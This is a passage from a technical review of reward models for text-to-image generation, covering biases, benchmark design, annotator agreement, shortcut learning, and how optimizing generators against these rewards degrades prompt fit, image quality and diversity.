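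The participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings. Still, the result makes it likely that the preference is in the training labels. The effect of the instructions also fits ImageReward's weaker preference for attractive faces, since its annotators were told to judge fidelity and the match to the prompt. But ImageReward also differs from PickScore and HPSv2.1 in its starting model and images, so the instructions may not be the cause.

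Whether preferring the more attractive face is an error therefore depends on what the score is for. If a reward model is meant to predict which face people will choose, scoring the more attractive one higher is correct. If the score is used to measure image quality, it is an error, because a plain face can be just as well drawn. When the prompt asks for an unattractive face, scoring the attractive one higher is an error for either use, unless people prefer an image that contradicts the prompt.

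Score differences by race and gender are harder to defend as a reflection of annotators' choices. The audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues doesn't compare the models' scores with human choices on the same images. VQAScore wasn't trained on preferences, so its ordering can't come from preference labels. Even if annotators did favor one group, a developer could reasonably decide that a score meant to represent image quality should not reproduce that preference.

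### When extra detail lowers the score

A reward model can also follow the prompt too closely. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that reward models built on CLIP or BLIP tend to give lower scores to images with more detail than the prompt mentions. They had language models write more detailed versions of 800 prompts without changing their subjects, then used six generators to make images from both versions.

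The table below shows average scores for three of the generators. In each cell, the first number is for images from the basic prompts and the second is for those from the detailed prompts.

| Score | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.333 → 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.188 → −0.078 | 0.955 → 0.914 | 0.982 → 0.967 |
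| HPSv2 | 0.267 → 0.264 | 0.277 → 0.276 | 0.279 → 0.278 |
| PickScore | 20.689 → 20.395 | 22.034 → 22.012 | 22.021 → 21.899 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.884 → 6.169 | 6.555 → 6.780 | 6.642 → 6.846 |

The detailed images from the other three generators also scored lower on every measure that uses the prompt and higher on the aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use it.

Ba and colleagues explain this by dividing the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t, written I(v;t), and the rest, I(v|t). They approximate the CLIP score as

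I(v;t) / √( I(t) · [I(v;t) + I(v|t)] )

where I(t) is the information in the text. Extra visual detail increases I(v|t), which appears only in the denominator. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and an image expresses all of them. With 5 units of extra detail, the score is 4 / √(4 · 9), or 0.67. With 12 units it is 4 / √(4 · 16), or 0.5, although the image follows the prompt just as well.

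The formula is an analogy, since CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. CLIP's score depends on the direction of the image vector, and a castle in the background turns that vector away from the vector for "a red cup" even when the cup is perfect.

Most of the drops are small. If we read PickScore's average difference as a Bradley-Terry gap, the plainer image has a 57% chance of winning with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a 50.5% chance with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. Some of the drop may also be justified, because a weaker generator can fail to depict the subject properly when the prompt gets longer. Ba and colleagues checked 1,000 items from a related dataset and found that 95% of the images met their requirements. That dataset came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so the check provides little evidence of how well Stable Diffusion 1.5 followed the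 detailed prompts.

Another of their experiments shows that preference-trained models don't always score richer images lower. It compared detailed images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with images that users had preferred in Pick-a-Pic. PickScore scored the detailed image higher in 75.4% of these pairs, HPSv2 in 71.6%, and CLIP in only 52.8%. The detailed images came from a newer generator than most of Pick-a-Pic's, and its better image quality may have outweighed any penalty for extra detail. The evidence for a penalty is stronger when the same generator produces both images.

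Calling the lower scores a mistake also assumes that the richer image is better. Ba and colleagues count it as better because of how they made it, not because people voted for it. Someone who types "a red cup" may like a carefully lit kitchen around it, but someone who asks for a single green triangle in a minimalist style probably wants nothing else in the picture.

### Scoring two images with two prompts

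The small drops for PickScore and HPSv2 could be the result of larger effects that nearly cancel. Extra detail may raise the image-only term because the picture looks better, but lower the interaction because the prompt doesn't mention the detail. A crossed test can measure the interaction by scoring both the plain and the detailed image with both the basic and the detailed prompt. Suppose the detailed image scores 0.1 points lower than the plain one under the basic prompt, but 1.5 points higher under the detailed prompt. The double difference, which is the change in the gap between the images when the prompt changes, is then 1.6 points, so the near tie under the basic prompt doesn't mean the model ignores the prompt.

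Winoground's text, image and group scores are the usual way to report crossed tests. A model that scored all four image-prompt pairs at random would earn the text score on 25% of examples, because it would have to get two independent comparisons right, each with a 50% chance. The same 25% applies to the image score. The group score requires both correct pairs to score higher than both incorrect ones. There are six ways to choose the two highest of four scores, and only one is right, so the chance level is 16.7%.

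A model without any interaction scores below these levels. It scores the same image higher under both prompts and the same prompt higher for both images, so its image and text scores are both zero. An image score below 25% can therefore mean either that a model matches images to the wrong prompts or that one image usually has a much higher image-only term than the other.

In the cup example, model 1 passes none of the three scores, model 2 passes only the text score, and model 3 passes only the image score. Model 3 fails the text score because of its offset, which doesn't affect how it ranks images. The image score is therefore the most useful of the three for a reward model. The double difference shows whether a failure comes from an interaction that is missing or too weak.

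The Winoground accuracies that Su and colleagues report for reward models count each image separately, so they give only a range for the text score. If a model is right for a share p of the images, its text score, the share of examples in which it is right for both images, is between 2p − 1 and p. For HPSv3, with an accuracy of 66.9%, the text score is between 33.8% and 66.9%. For HPSv2, with 54.2%, it is between 8.4% and 54.2%, so it could be well above or well below chance. Neither range constrains the image score, which requires comparing the two images under the same caption.

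The 365 spatial pairs could also be used for a crossed test, since each pair already comes with two prompts. Scoring both images with the altered prompt too would add only 730 scores per model. People would first have to confirm that each altered image matches the altered prompt, because the checks that Tang and colleagues describe require only that its layout differ from the original's. With the altered prompt, the altered image would then be the correct choice in every pair. SpatialScore's accuracy would fall from 95.8% to 4.2% if it had been choosing purely by recognizing the original images, but should stay about the same if it compares each image with the spatial relations in the prompt.

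## Human labels and benchmarks as a standard of comparison

The 365 spatial pairs have a known right answer because GPT-5 was used to deliberately change the prompt. Most test sets for reward models record only which image a person preferred.

A preference label squeezes several judgments into one choice. For two images, let F be the first image's lead in fit to the prompt, Q its lead in visual quality and T its lead in the annotator's personal taste. As a rough model, the annotator picks the first image when

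w_F · F + w_Q · Q + T > 0

where the weights w_F and w_Q depend on the instructions and the person. The label keeps only the sign of the sum. If the first image leads in both fit and quality, a model that measures only fit and a model that measures only quality will both agree with the annotator. They disagree only when one image fits better and the other looks better, and then the label depends on the weights. HPD v2's rules, for example, give Q more weight than F.

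High accuracy could still prove that a model uses the prompt if it exceeded the best accuracy any image-only model could reach on the same pairs. The LAION aesthetic predictor is an image-only model, so its accuracy is a lower bound on that limit. On HPDv3's test pairs, it again beats ImageReward, 59.9% to 58.6%. Average scores for whole generators are no more informative. Ma and colleagues compared several models' rankings of 11 generators with a human ranking, and the rank correlation was 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.76 for the aesthetic predictor.

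Asking people to rate an image's fit to the prompt separately from its quality helps, but the fit ratings may still reflect quality. Xu and colleagues found that people gave lower scores to the images the aesthetic predictor ranked lowest than to those CLIP or BLIP ranked lowest. They suggest that when an image is bad enough, people also become less willing to say it shows what the text describes.

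### How often people agree

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 image pairs from 40 prompts outside the test set. Two researchers chose the same image 71.2% of the time, and two annotators did so 65.3% of the time. ImageReward also agreed with individual annotators 65.3% of the time, so on this measure it was as good as another annotator. It agreed with the annotators' majority choice on 70.5% of pairs, though the reported spread was 18.6 points either way.

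One annotator labeled each test prompt, and inspectors checked the work. The project turned away applicants who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators, and Xu and colleagues then took the 466 test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. The annotators are therefore not a random sample of opinion.

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. Suppose a share p of annotators would choose the first image of a pair. Two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always picks the majority's choice matches a random annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If every pair were equally contested, 65.3% agreement would imply a majority of about 78%, which is also the score such a model would get. If annotators were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on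 the rest, the same agreement rate would mean the model scored 65.3%.

HPSv3's 66.8% on ImageReward's test pairs could therefore be close to the ceiling or about 11 points below it. These limits are rough because the agreement figure comes from a small sample and the test annotators were more consistent than average. If the score is close to the ceiling, a model that learned to use the prompt better could score only slightly higher.

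### Ties and disputed pairs

Annotators often can't choose between two images, and most training sets leave those pairs out. ImageReward's annotators sorted four to nine images into five slots, with at most two images per slot. Images in the same slot count as tied and give no training pair. Nine images always produce at least four ties. The 10,000 candidate prompts had 177,304 possible pairs. If the 8,878 valid prompts had a proportional share of these, about 157,000, then ties removed roughly 13%, leaving the 136,892 pairs in the dataset.

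Ma and colleagues, who developed HPSv3, filtered much more strictly. They had 9 to 19 people vote on each pair and set a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset. For training, they used only the annotated pairs with a confidence of at least 95%. This confidence isn't simply the share of votes, since in one of their examples eight votes out of nine gave a confidence of 0.98.

Filtering pairs by how much voters agree removes careless votes and real uncertainty, but it may also remove the pairs from which a model would learn to use the prompt. In 900 of a hypothetical 1,000 pairs, the same image fits the prompt better and looks better, and 95% of people prefer it. In the other 100, one image fits the prompt better and the other looks better, and people split 60 to 40. If ten people vote on each pair and a pair is kept only when at least nine agree, about 823 of the 900 easy pairs remain, but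 only about 5 of the 100 conflicting ones. The conflicting pairs' share of the data falls from 10% to 0.6%.

Filtering for annotator agreement should keep pairs in which one image clearly fails to follow the prompt. If someone asked for a dog and one picture shows a cat, nearly everyone will choose the dog. The pairs most likely to be dropped are those in which the more attractive image has a small error, such as a wrong count or position. Strict instructions could keep these pairs but give them an unhelpful label. If all the annotators follow a rule to put appearance first, they will agree, and a model trained on the pair will learn to prefer the better-looking image.

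Ma and colleagues also used a model to filter the pairs in HPD v2. They trained it on a hand-picked set of pairs, using the same architecture and method as for HPSv3. The final training mix includes 250,000 of the HPD v2 pairs that passed the filter. If the filtering model had learned to favor appearance over fit to the prompt, it could have discarded pairs whose labels favored the image that fit the prompt better.

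Nobody appears to have checked whether the filtering disproportionately removed pairs in which prompt fit and appearance conflict. HPSv3 does much better than older models on spatial relations, so the filtering can't have removed everything that depends on the prompt, though the improvement may come from its VLM instead. A direct check would compare how often fit and appearance conflict in the rejected and accepted pairs.

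Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, set an even stricter standard for the new pairs in their training data. Three experts rated each image from 1 to 10, and the team kept a pair only if all three preferred the same image and the scores differed by more than 5 points. But the team wrote the prompts for these pairs to fill gaps in existing datasets, where requests for legible text or logical reasoning are less common. A misspelled sign is easy to see, so a strict filter may do less damage with prompts like these.

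### What the benchmarks measure

Three newer benchmarks deal with the mixed label in different ways. MJ-Bench has separate preference data for text-image alignment, safety, image quality and social bias, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025), who built MJ-Bench, say that a judge of images should help correct hallucination, bias and unsafe or low-quality output.

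Only the alignment part bears directly on prompt use, and an average over all four parts can hide a weakness there. An image-only model could do well on quality. On safety, favoring images that follow the prompt may even be a disadvantage, because the safer image can be the one that leaves out something harmful the prompt asked for. The alignment pairs could also contain a shortcut that lets a model pick the preferred image without using the prompt.

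Omni-RewardBench, the benchmark that accompanies *Omni-Reward* (2025), gives a written criterion for each comparison, so one image in a pair can win on accuracy and the other on style. This makes the labels much less ambiguous, but a model has to use the criterion as well as the prompt.

Omni-RewardBench has versions with and without ties. In the version with ties, "tie" is a third possible answer, so random guessing scores 33% rather than 50%. A model such as PickScore almost never gives two images exactly the same score, so the evaluator has to choose how small a difference counts as a tie. Changing that threshold can change the model's accuracy even though the scores it gives the images stay the same.

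*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) keeps the single label for overall preference but uses harder pairs. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs, with prompts taken from five existing benchmarks to test skills such as composition, reasoning and text rendering. The images come from recent generators, including GPT-image-1, Imagen 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and FLUX.

Before collecting human votes, Hu and colleagues showed each pair to nine VLMs in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts. They discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three people then judged each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues removed pairs with widely differing ratings, an average near the middle or a tied vote. They kept about half of the pairs.

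MMRB2 therefore keeps pairs that are clear to people but hard for models. HPSv3's filter also required people to agree, but it didn't remove pairs that were easy for models. If VLMs tend to miss prompt errors that people notice, MMRB2 will contain many such errors. But the labels don't record why an image won, so people may have chosen some winners for their anatomy or lighting instead.

Human agreement was 95.3% on the text-to-image pairs that remained after Hu and colleagues removed the disputed ones. Because of this filtering, we can learn little about the two groups of annotators by comparing that figure with ImageReward's 65.3%.

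### Scores on MMRB2

The table combines results from Hu and colleagues with later ones from Kan and colleagues and from *VIEScore2* (2026), which introduces an evaluator that scores one image at a time. "Together" means the model receives both images at once.

| Model | Images judged | Accuracy, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | together | 74.4% |
| RubricRM-Gen-9B | together | 72.0% |
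| GPT-5 | together | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | together | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | together | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | separately | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | together | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | together | 59.4% |
| VQAScore | separately | 58.3% |
| VIEScore2 | separately | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | separately | 56.6% |
| ImageReward | separately | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | together | 50.4% |

ImageReward is only a little better than chance on these pairs, although it reached 65.1% on its own test pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may score slightly lower than they should because they were among the nine VLMs used to filter the pairs. Removing pairs on which nearly all nine agreed also removed many that these two would have judged correctly. Gemini 3 Pro took no part in the filtering.

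Hu and colleagues report that accuracy on MMRB2 correlates strongly with best-of-n results. For text-to-image, they had different judges choose among several images per prompt and measured the outcome on GenAI-Bench. MMRB2 therefore seems useful for choosing a judge. But the correlation doesn't show that the better judges win by using the prompt, since a judge that is better at spotting malformed hands would also choose better images. Running an image-only model on the 1,000 pairs would show how many of them require the prompt.

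### Order effects and tied scores

Like Tang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues test every pair in both orders to offset any preference for one position, but the averaged scores don't show how often a model's two answers contradict each other. Gemini 3 Pro could be right in both orders on 48.8% to 74.4% of the pairs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the range is 0.8% to 50.4%, so its near-chance result could come from judging pairs badly or from nearly always choosing the same position.

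Hu and colleagues also count the two orders as independent observations, which makes the results look more precise than they are. For Gemini 3 Pro, 2,000 independent judgments would give a 95% sampling error of about 1.9 points. If the model always gives the same verdict in both orders, there are only 1,000 independent observations and the error is about 2.7 points. The 2.4-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and RubricRM-Gen-9B is too small to rank them with confidence.

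Order effects can also weaken the filter for easy pairs. A VLM that always picks the first image chooses each image once when the pair is shown in both orders. If two of the nine VLMs did this, at most 16 of the 18 verdicts (88.9%) could agree. This is just under the threshold, so Hu and colleagues would never discard a pair. Real VLMs are less extreme, but even a partial preference for one position would let some easy pairs through.

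Scoring the images separately avoids order effects but creates ties. On the 1,000 text-to-image pairs, *VIEScore2* reports 415 ties for its own evaluator and 285 for GPT-5.6-terra, which also gave unreadable output on 59 pairs. These ties make the accuracies hard to interpret. VIEScore2's accuracy is 57.4%. If a tie earns half a point, it was right on about 63% of the untied pairs. If ties are excluded, it was right on 57.4% of the untied pairs. If ties count as errors, it must have been right on 98% of them, which is implausible.

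*Think Before You Score* (2026) excludes ties from its main accuracy figures for models that score single images and reports the results with ties in an appendix. Excluding ties can inflate the accuracy of a model that often gives tied scores. Suppose a model gives different scores to the two images in only 300 of 1,000 pairs and ranks 270 of those pairs correctly. Its accuracy is 90% without the ties and 62% if each tie earns half a point. Two papers can therefore report very different accuracies on MMRB2 from the same scores.

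Qwen3-VL-8B appears in the table twice, and was 2.8 points more accurate when it judged the images together. GPT-5.6-terra, judging images separately, scored 9.1 points below the older GPT-5. These two results come from different procedures, so they do not show that the newer model is worse at judging images.

### Why rankings change between test sets

Ma and colleagues report accuracies for CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor on four test sets, and these results show how much the choice of test set matters.

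| Test set | CLIP | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% | 56.8% | 4.0 |
| ImageReward | 57.1% | 57.4% | −0.3 |
| HPDv3 | 48.6% | 59.9% | −11.3 |
| HPD v2 | 65.1% | 76.8% | −11.7 |

CLIP does better only on Pick-a-Pic, where people judged images for prompts they had written themselves. They knew what they wanted, so they may have cared more about how well an image fit the prompt. HPD v2 and HPDv3 used hired annotators, who were told not to judge by the prompt alone.

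Weak generators also make HPD v2 easier for an image-only model, and HPDv3 still includes images from some of them. It has almost 20,000 images from GLIDE and nearly 19,000 from VQ-Diffusion, along with images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev. It also includes photographs, which a model could learn to recognize without using the prompt.

MMRB2 avoids the oldest generators, but a judge model could still raise its score by recognizing the two generators and choosing the one people usually prefer. Hu and colleagues found that judges agreed with people less often when both images came from the same generator, by up to 12%. This may be partly because judges rely on recognizing generators, but two images from one generator are probably also closer in quality, which would make the choice harder.

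Shared training data can also change the ranking. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's architecture separately on each of three existing datasets and compared the resulting models with the final model, which they trained on a mixture that includes HPDv3.

| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
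| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| HPSv3's full mixture | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Of the three models trained on a single dataset, the one whose training data came from the same source as the test scores highest on each of the first three tests. The advantage ranges from about 2 points on HPD v2 to 6 on Pick-a-Pic. Differences in the datasets' annotators, instructions and image generators are enough to produce this advantage, even if no test pairs leaked into the training data.

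On HPDv3's test pairs, HPSv3 beats HPSv2 by 11.6 points (76.9% to 65.3%). But HPSv3's architecture reaches only 66.6% when trained on HPD v2 alone, so most of the lead comes from HPSv3's training mixture. That mixture may have made HPSv3 better at predicting people's preferences in general, or better at predicting HPDv3's particular kind of label. HPSv3's lead on ImageReward's test is much smaller, which suggests the second explanation is at least partly right.

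Sharing only prompts between training and test data may matter less. VIEScore2 was trained partly on EvalMuse, a dataset of generated images with human ratings, and tested on 2,000 other examples. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.76 when training had included the same family of prompts and 0.78 when it hadn't. This result is also somewhat reassuring about RubricRM, which was trained partly on EvalMuse, one of MMRB2's five prompt sources. Hu and colleagues took MMRB2's prompts only from the test portions of those sources.

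### When the unused input is the picture

Tests of models that score written answers about images have a close counterpart to removing the prompt. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on pairs of answers to the same question about a picture. Both answers in a pair share the picture, just as both images in a pair share the prompt in image preference data.

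They built their reward models on InternVL2-8B, a VLM, and used three preference datasets called VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. For each dataset, they tried removing the picture during training, testing or both. The table gives pair accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| Picture in training | Picture in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
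| no | no | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| no | yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| yes | no | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Models trained and tested without pictures lost only 1.2 points on average, so the answers alone were enough to predict almost all the labels that the full model predicted. A model trained with pictures but tested without them lost 2.8 points. On POVID, a model could reach 99.5% accuracy without any picture, so a score of 100% there is little evidence that a model can judge whether an answer matches a picture.

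POVID's construction explains much of this. Its wrong answers are correct answers with added invented details, which often have little to do with the question. A model can learn to reject irrelevant details without checking whether they are true. Length is another clue, since the better answer is longer in only 31.5% of POVID's pairs, compared with 67.8% of RLHF-V's. But balancing the lengths in the test sets lowered the text-only models' accuracy only slightly, so they must have used other clues as well.

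These clues didn't carry over to other datasets. When Li and colleagues tested each model on the two datasets it hadn't trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. In one case, the model trained on POVID scored 47.8%, below chance.

To test whether the text shortcut was responsible, they split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs the text-only model got right and the pairs it got wrong. The full model, which also received the pictures, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. A gap this large suggests that the full model relied heavily on the same clues as the text-only one, although almost any two models would show some gap because some pairs are difficult or have wrong labels.

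Their correction trains the two models side by side and gives each pair a weight:

weight = L_text / (L_full + L_text)

L_text is the text-only model's loss on the pair, and L_full is the full model's. When L_full is 0.3, a pair that is easy to judge from the text alone, with an L_text of 0.1, gets a weight of 0.25. A pair whose text is misleading, with an L_text of 1.5, gets a weight of 0.83. The full model therefore learns most from pairs that the text alone doesn't explain. The text-only model isn't needed after training.

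The correction raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, but lowered it from 91.4% to 90.2% on held-out pairs from the training dataset. A developer who compared the two versions only on the held-out pairs would have chosen the one that relied more on the shortcut.

The shortcut also affected which answers the reward models selected. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, a reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded it. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied questions about pictures, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. The score fell to 39.9 when the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the answers, and rose to 44.5 when the corrected version did. The corrected models did better than the ordinary ones for all three training datasets on all three benchmarks.

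## What happens when image generators are optimized against these rewards

Reinforcement learning changes which images a generator makes, so a reward preference that seldom mattered during best-of-n selection can come to dominate its output. The effect is easiest to see with a reward that never receives the prompt. Hong and colleagues note that DDPO, a 2023 reinforcement-learning method, used one such reward, the LAION aesthetic predictor.

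If training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL penalty, the best possible generator has a known formula. For two images x₁ and x₂ and one prompt c,

new odds of x₁ over x₂ = original odds · e^([r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)] / β)

Suppose that for a prompt asking for a flat logo, the original generator produces 99 logos for every photographic portrait, and the aesthetic predictor scores portraits 1 point higher than logos. With β at 0.5, portraits make up 7% of the new generator's images. With β at 0.2 they make up 60%, and with β at 0.1 more than 99%. The prompt still affects the images through the original odds, but if the penalty is weak enough, the reward outweighs them.

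The formula also covers rewards that take the prompt as input. Training then makes portraits rarer if the logo's better fit to the prompt outweighs the portrait's looks in the reward, and more common otherwise. β affects only the size of the change.

Real training runs usually stop well short of this limit, and mild training on an image-only reward can be harmless. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. For each prompt, they generated 16 candidates and paired those with the highest and lowest aesthetic scores. They then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't score new images during training. The aesthetic scores of BrushNet, one of their two generators, rose on both benchmarks, and neither its CLIP score nor its VQAScore fell. But the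 unmasked part of the picture limits what can go in the gap, so a text-to-image generator has more freedom to drift from the prompt.

### How a small gap becomes a full-sized signal

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train image generators on a reward. Each update has four steps:

1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt. The group size in *Pref-GRPO* is eight.
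2. The reward model scores each image.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage.
4. The update makes the steps that produced images with positive advantages more likely, and those behind negative advantages less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a KL penalty hold the update back.

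In an invented example, a generator makes four images for the prompt "a red cup on a table". All four match the prompt, but two have more saturated colors and score 0.29, while the others score 0.27. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this difference of 0.02 means only a 50.5% chance that a person prefers a more saturated image over one of the others. The scores have a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the more saturated images get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

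If two of the cups are red and two are blue, and the red ones score 2 points higher, the advantages are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a trivial gap count as much as an important one. A small standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. At 0.01, the penalty counts for a hundredth as much as it does at 1.

*Pref-GRPO* calls this an "illusory advantage". It is especially relevant to the image-only term for two reasons. First, if all the images in a group fit the prompt equally well or badly, the interaction term is nearly the same for all of them, so almost the entire signal comes from looks. A generator that always draws three stop signs when asked for four will learn nothing about counting from such a group, but it may learn to draw glossier signs. Second, only prompts about red cups push the generator toward red cups, while every prompt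 can push it toward saturated colors, and that effect can add up over thousands of updates.

### Preference scores up, prompt fit down

*Pref-GRPO* contains a clear example of this with HPSv2. It trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, once with HPSv2 as the reward and once with UnifiedReward, then tested how well the images fit their prompts on three benchmarks. GenEval and T2I-CompBench test objects and their properties. UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark, has 600 prompts that were not in the training data, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image against one to five specific requirements.

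| Measure | Before training | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.88 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.31 |
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.3% | 58.8% | 63.6% |
| UniGenBench, style | 83.9% | 75.2% | 86.1% |
| GenEval, overall | 62.9% | 59.3% | 67.3% |
| GenEval, counting | 71.6% | 62.8% | 72.3% |
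| T2I-CompBench, position in the picture | 28.0 | 22.1 | 28.9 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 62.7 | 66.1 | 67.4 |

After training on HPSv2, the generator scored higher on every preference measure and lower overall on every test of prompt fit. Style fell the most of UniGenBench's ten categories, as one would expect if the generator gave every picture the same vivid look, including pictures that were supposed to look different. Counting and position also fell, and HPSv2 does little better than chance on both in most of the fixed-image tests. But texture improved, and so did GenEval's position score, from 18.5% to 21.0%.

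Training on UnifiedReward improved prompt fit on all three benchmarks, so optimizing a learned reward doesn't have to damage prompt fit. But as training continued, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style while the reward kept rising.

A controlled comparison by Su and colleagues shows that pair accuracy does not predict such damage. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against the two versions of their Qwen3-2B reward model, which both reach 66.3% pair accuracy on ImageReward's test pairs. GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50 with the version trained only on preference pairs, but reached 61.5% with the version that also learned from shared-image pairs. Both generators' images had an average aesthetic score of 6.42, so that score would not have revealed the difference either.

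In best-of-n selection, the gap between the same two reward models was much smaller, with the preference-only model only marginally worse. Even weak rewards seem fairly safe for selection. When PickScore chose among FLUX.1-Schnell's images, GenEval accuracy was 70.1% with 4 candidates and 71.6% with 50. PickScore can only choose from images made by the original generator, which mostly follows the prompt.

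For HPSv3, the published evidence that optimized generators stop following prompts consists mainly of single pictures. One is the photorealistic portrait that Su and colleagues got from a prompt for a vector logo. *AutoRubric-T2I* shows another, from a prompt for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps on HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. Both papers propose a competing reward, and their hand-picked pictures don't show how often such failures happen. But two separate groups saw images drift toward pictures of people, and HPSv3 is one of the models that score attractive faces higher.

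Some tests of prompt fit check only for the requested objects, so they could pass an image that also contains something unwanted, such as the added person.

### Defects the rewards don't penalize

An image of a woman with three arms playing tennis can match every word of the prompt "a woman playing tennis". Visual defects are therefore a separate problem from images no longer matching the prompt, and a reward that depends heavily on the prompt may do nothing to prevent them.

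Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a generator with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on three rewards. These were HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture; and ORM, a VLM tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They also trained on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together, and tracked eight measures during training.

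Each reward mainly improved the measures that resembled it. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for objects and prompt match. The images became oversaturated, and the smaller generator's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM instead raised prompt-match scores and lowered scores for looks, and the images became simple scenes centered on the requested objects.

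Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found a similar trade-off when they optimized CLIP alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Optimizing a reward that focuses on the prompt can therefore also do harm, by making the images look worse.

All of Hong and colleagues' training setups produced distorted rackets, duplicated limbs or merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they took their 202 pairs of clean and flawed images and counted how often each reward model scored the clean image higher.

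| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPSv2 is close to chance on these pairs, and the aesthetic predictor tends to score the flawed image higher. Grounding DINO and ORM usually score the clean image higher when they give the two images different scores, but they tie on about 70% or more of the pairs. A tie doesn't train the generator to avoid the defect. If every image in a GRPO group has the same score, all the advantages are zero.

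These counts also help explain why combining rewards solved only part of the problem. Training on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together gave steadier and more balanced gains than training on either alone, but the images were still oversaturated and had defects. A sum of two rewards can penalize a defect only if at least one of them does. When Grounding DINO gives two images the same score, HPSv2 alone determines which ranks higher, and HPSv2 scored the flawed image higher almost half the time. Hong and colleagues also found that training remained biased toward increasing HPSv2's part of the combined reward.

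Their results on WISE differ between the smaller and larger versions of Janus-Pro. WISE is a benchmark that uses GPT-4o to judge images. One of its prompts asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the picture should show mooncakes. Training on HPSv2 raised the smaller model's score for consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.30 and its score for realism from 0.36 to 0.45. It lowered the larger model's consistency from 0.43 to 0.42 and its realism from 0.55 to 0.47. A weak generator may gain so much from better-formed images that even an imperfect reward helps, while the same reward can harm a generator that already draws well.

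### Lost variety

A generator can follow every prompt, make no visible mistakes and still produce nearly the same picture each time it gets the same prompt. This can happen even with a perfect reward. In the formula at the start of this section, as β approaches zero, the best generator puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring image for each prompt.

An image-only preference reduces diversity in a different way, by making images for different prompts resemble each other. Measuring both kinds of loss requires checking how much the images for a single prompt differ, and whether images for unrelated prompts have come to share the same face, lighting or composition. Hong and colleagues remark that training on Grounding DINO or ORM reduced diversity, but they judged this by eye and did not measure it.

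### Why the training reward can't judge the result

Testing on new prompts, the usual check for memorized training data, is less useful for detecting whether a generator exploits the reward. A generator that has learned to raise the reward by saturating colors will do so just as well on prompts it has never seen.

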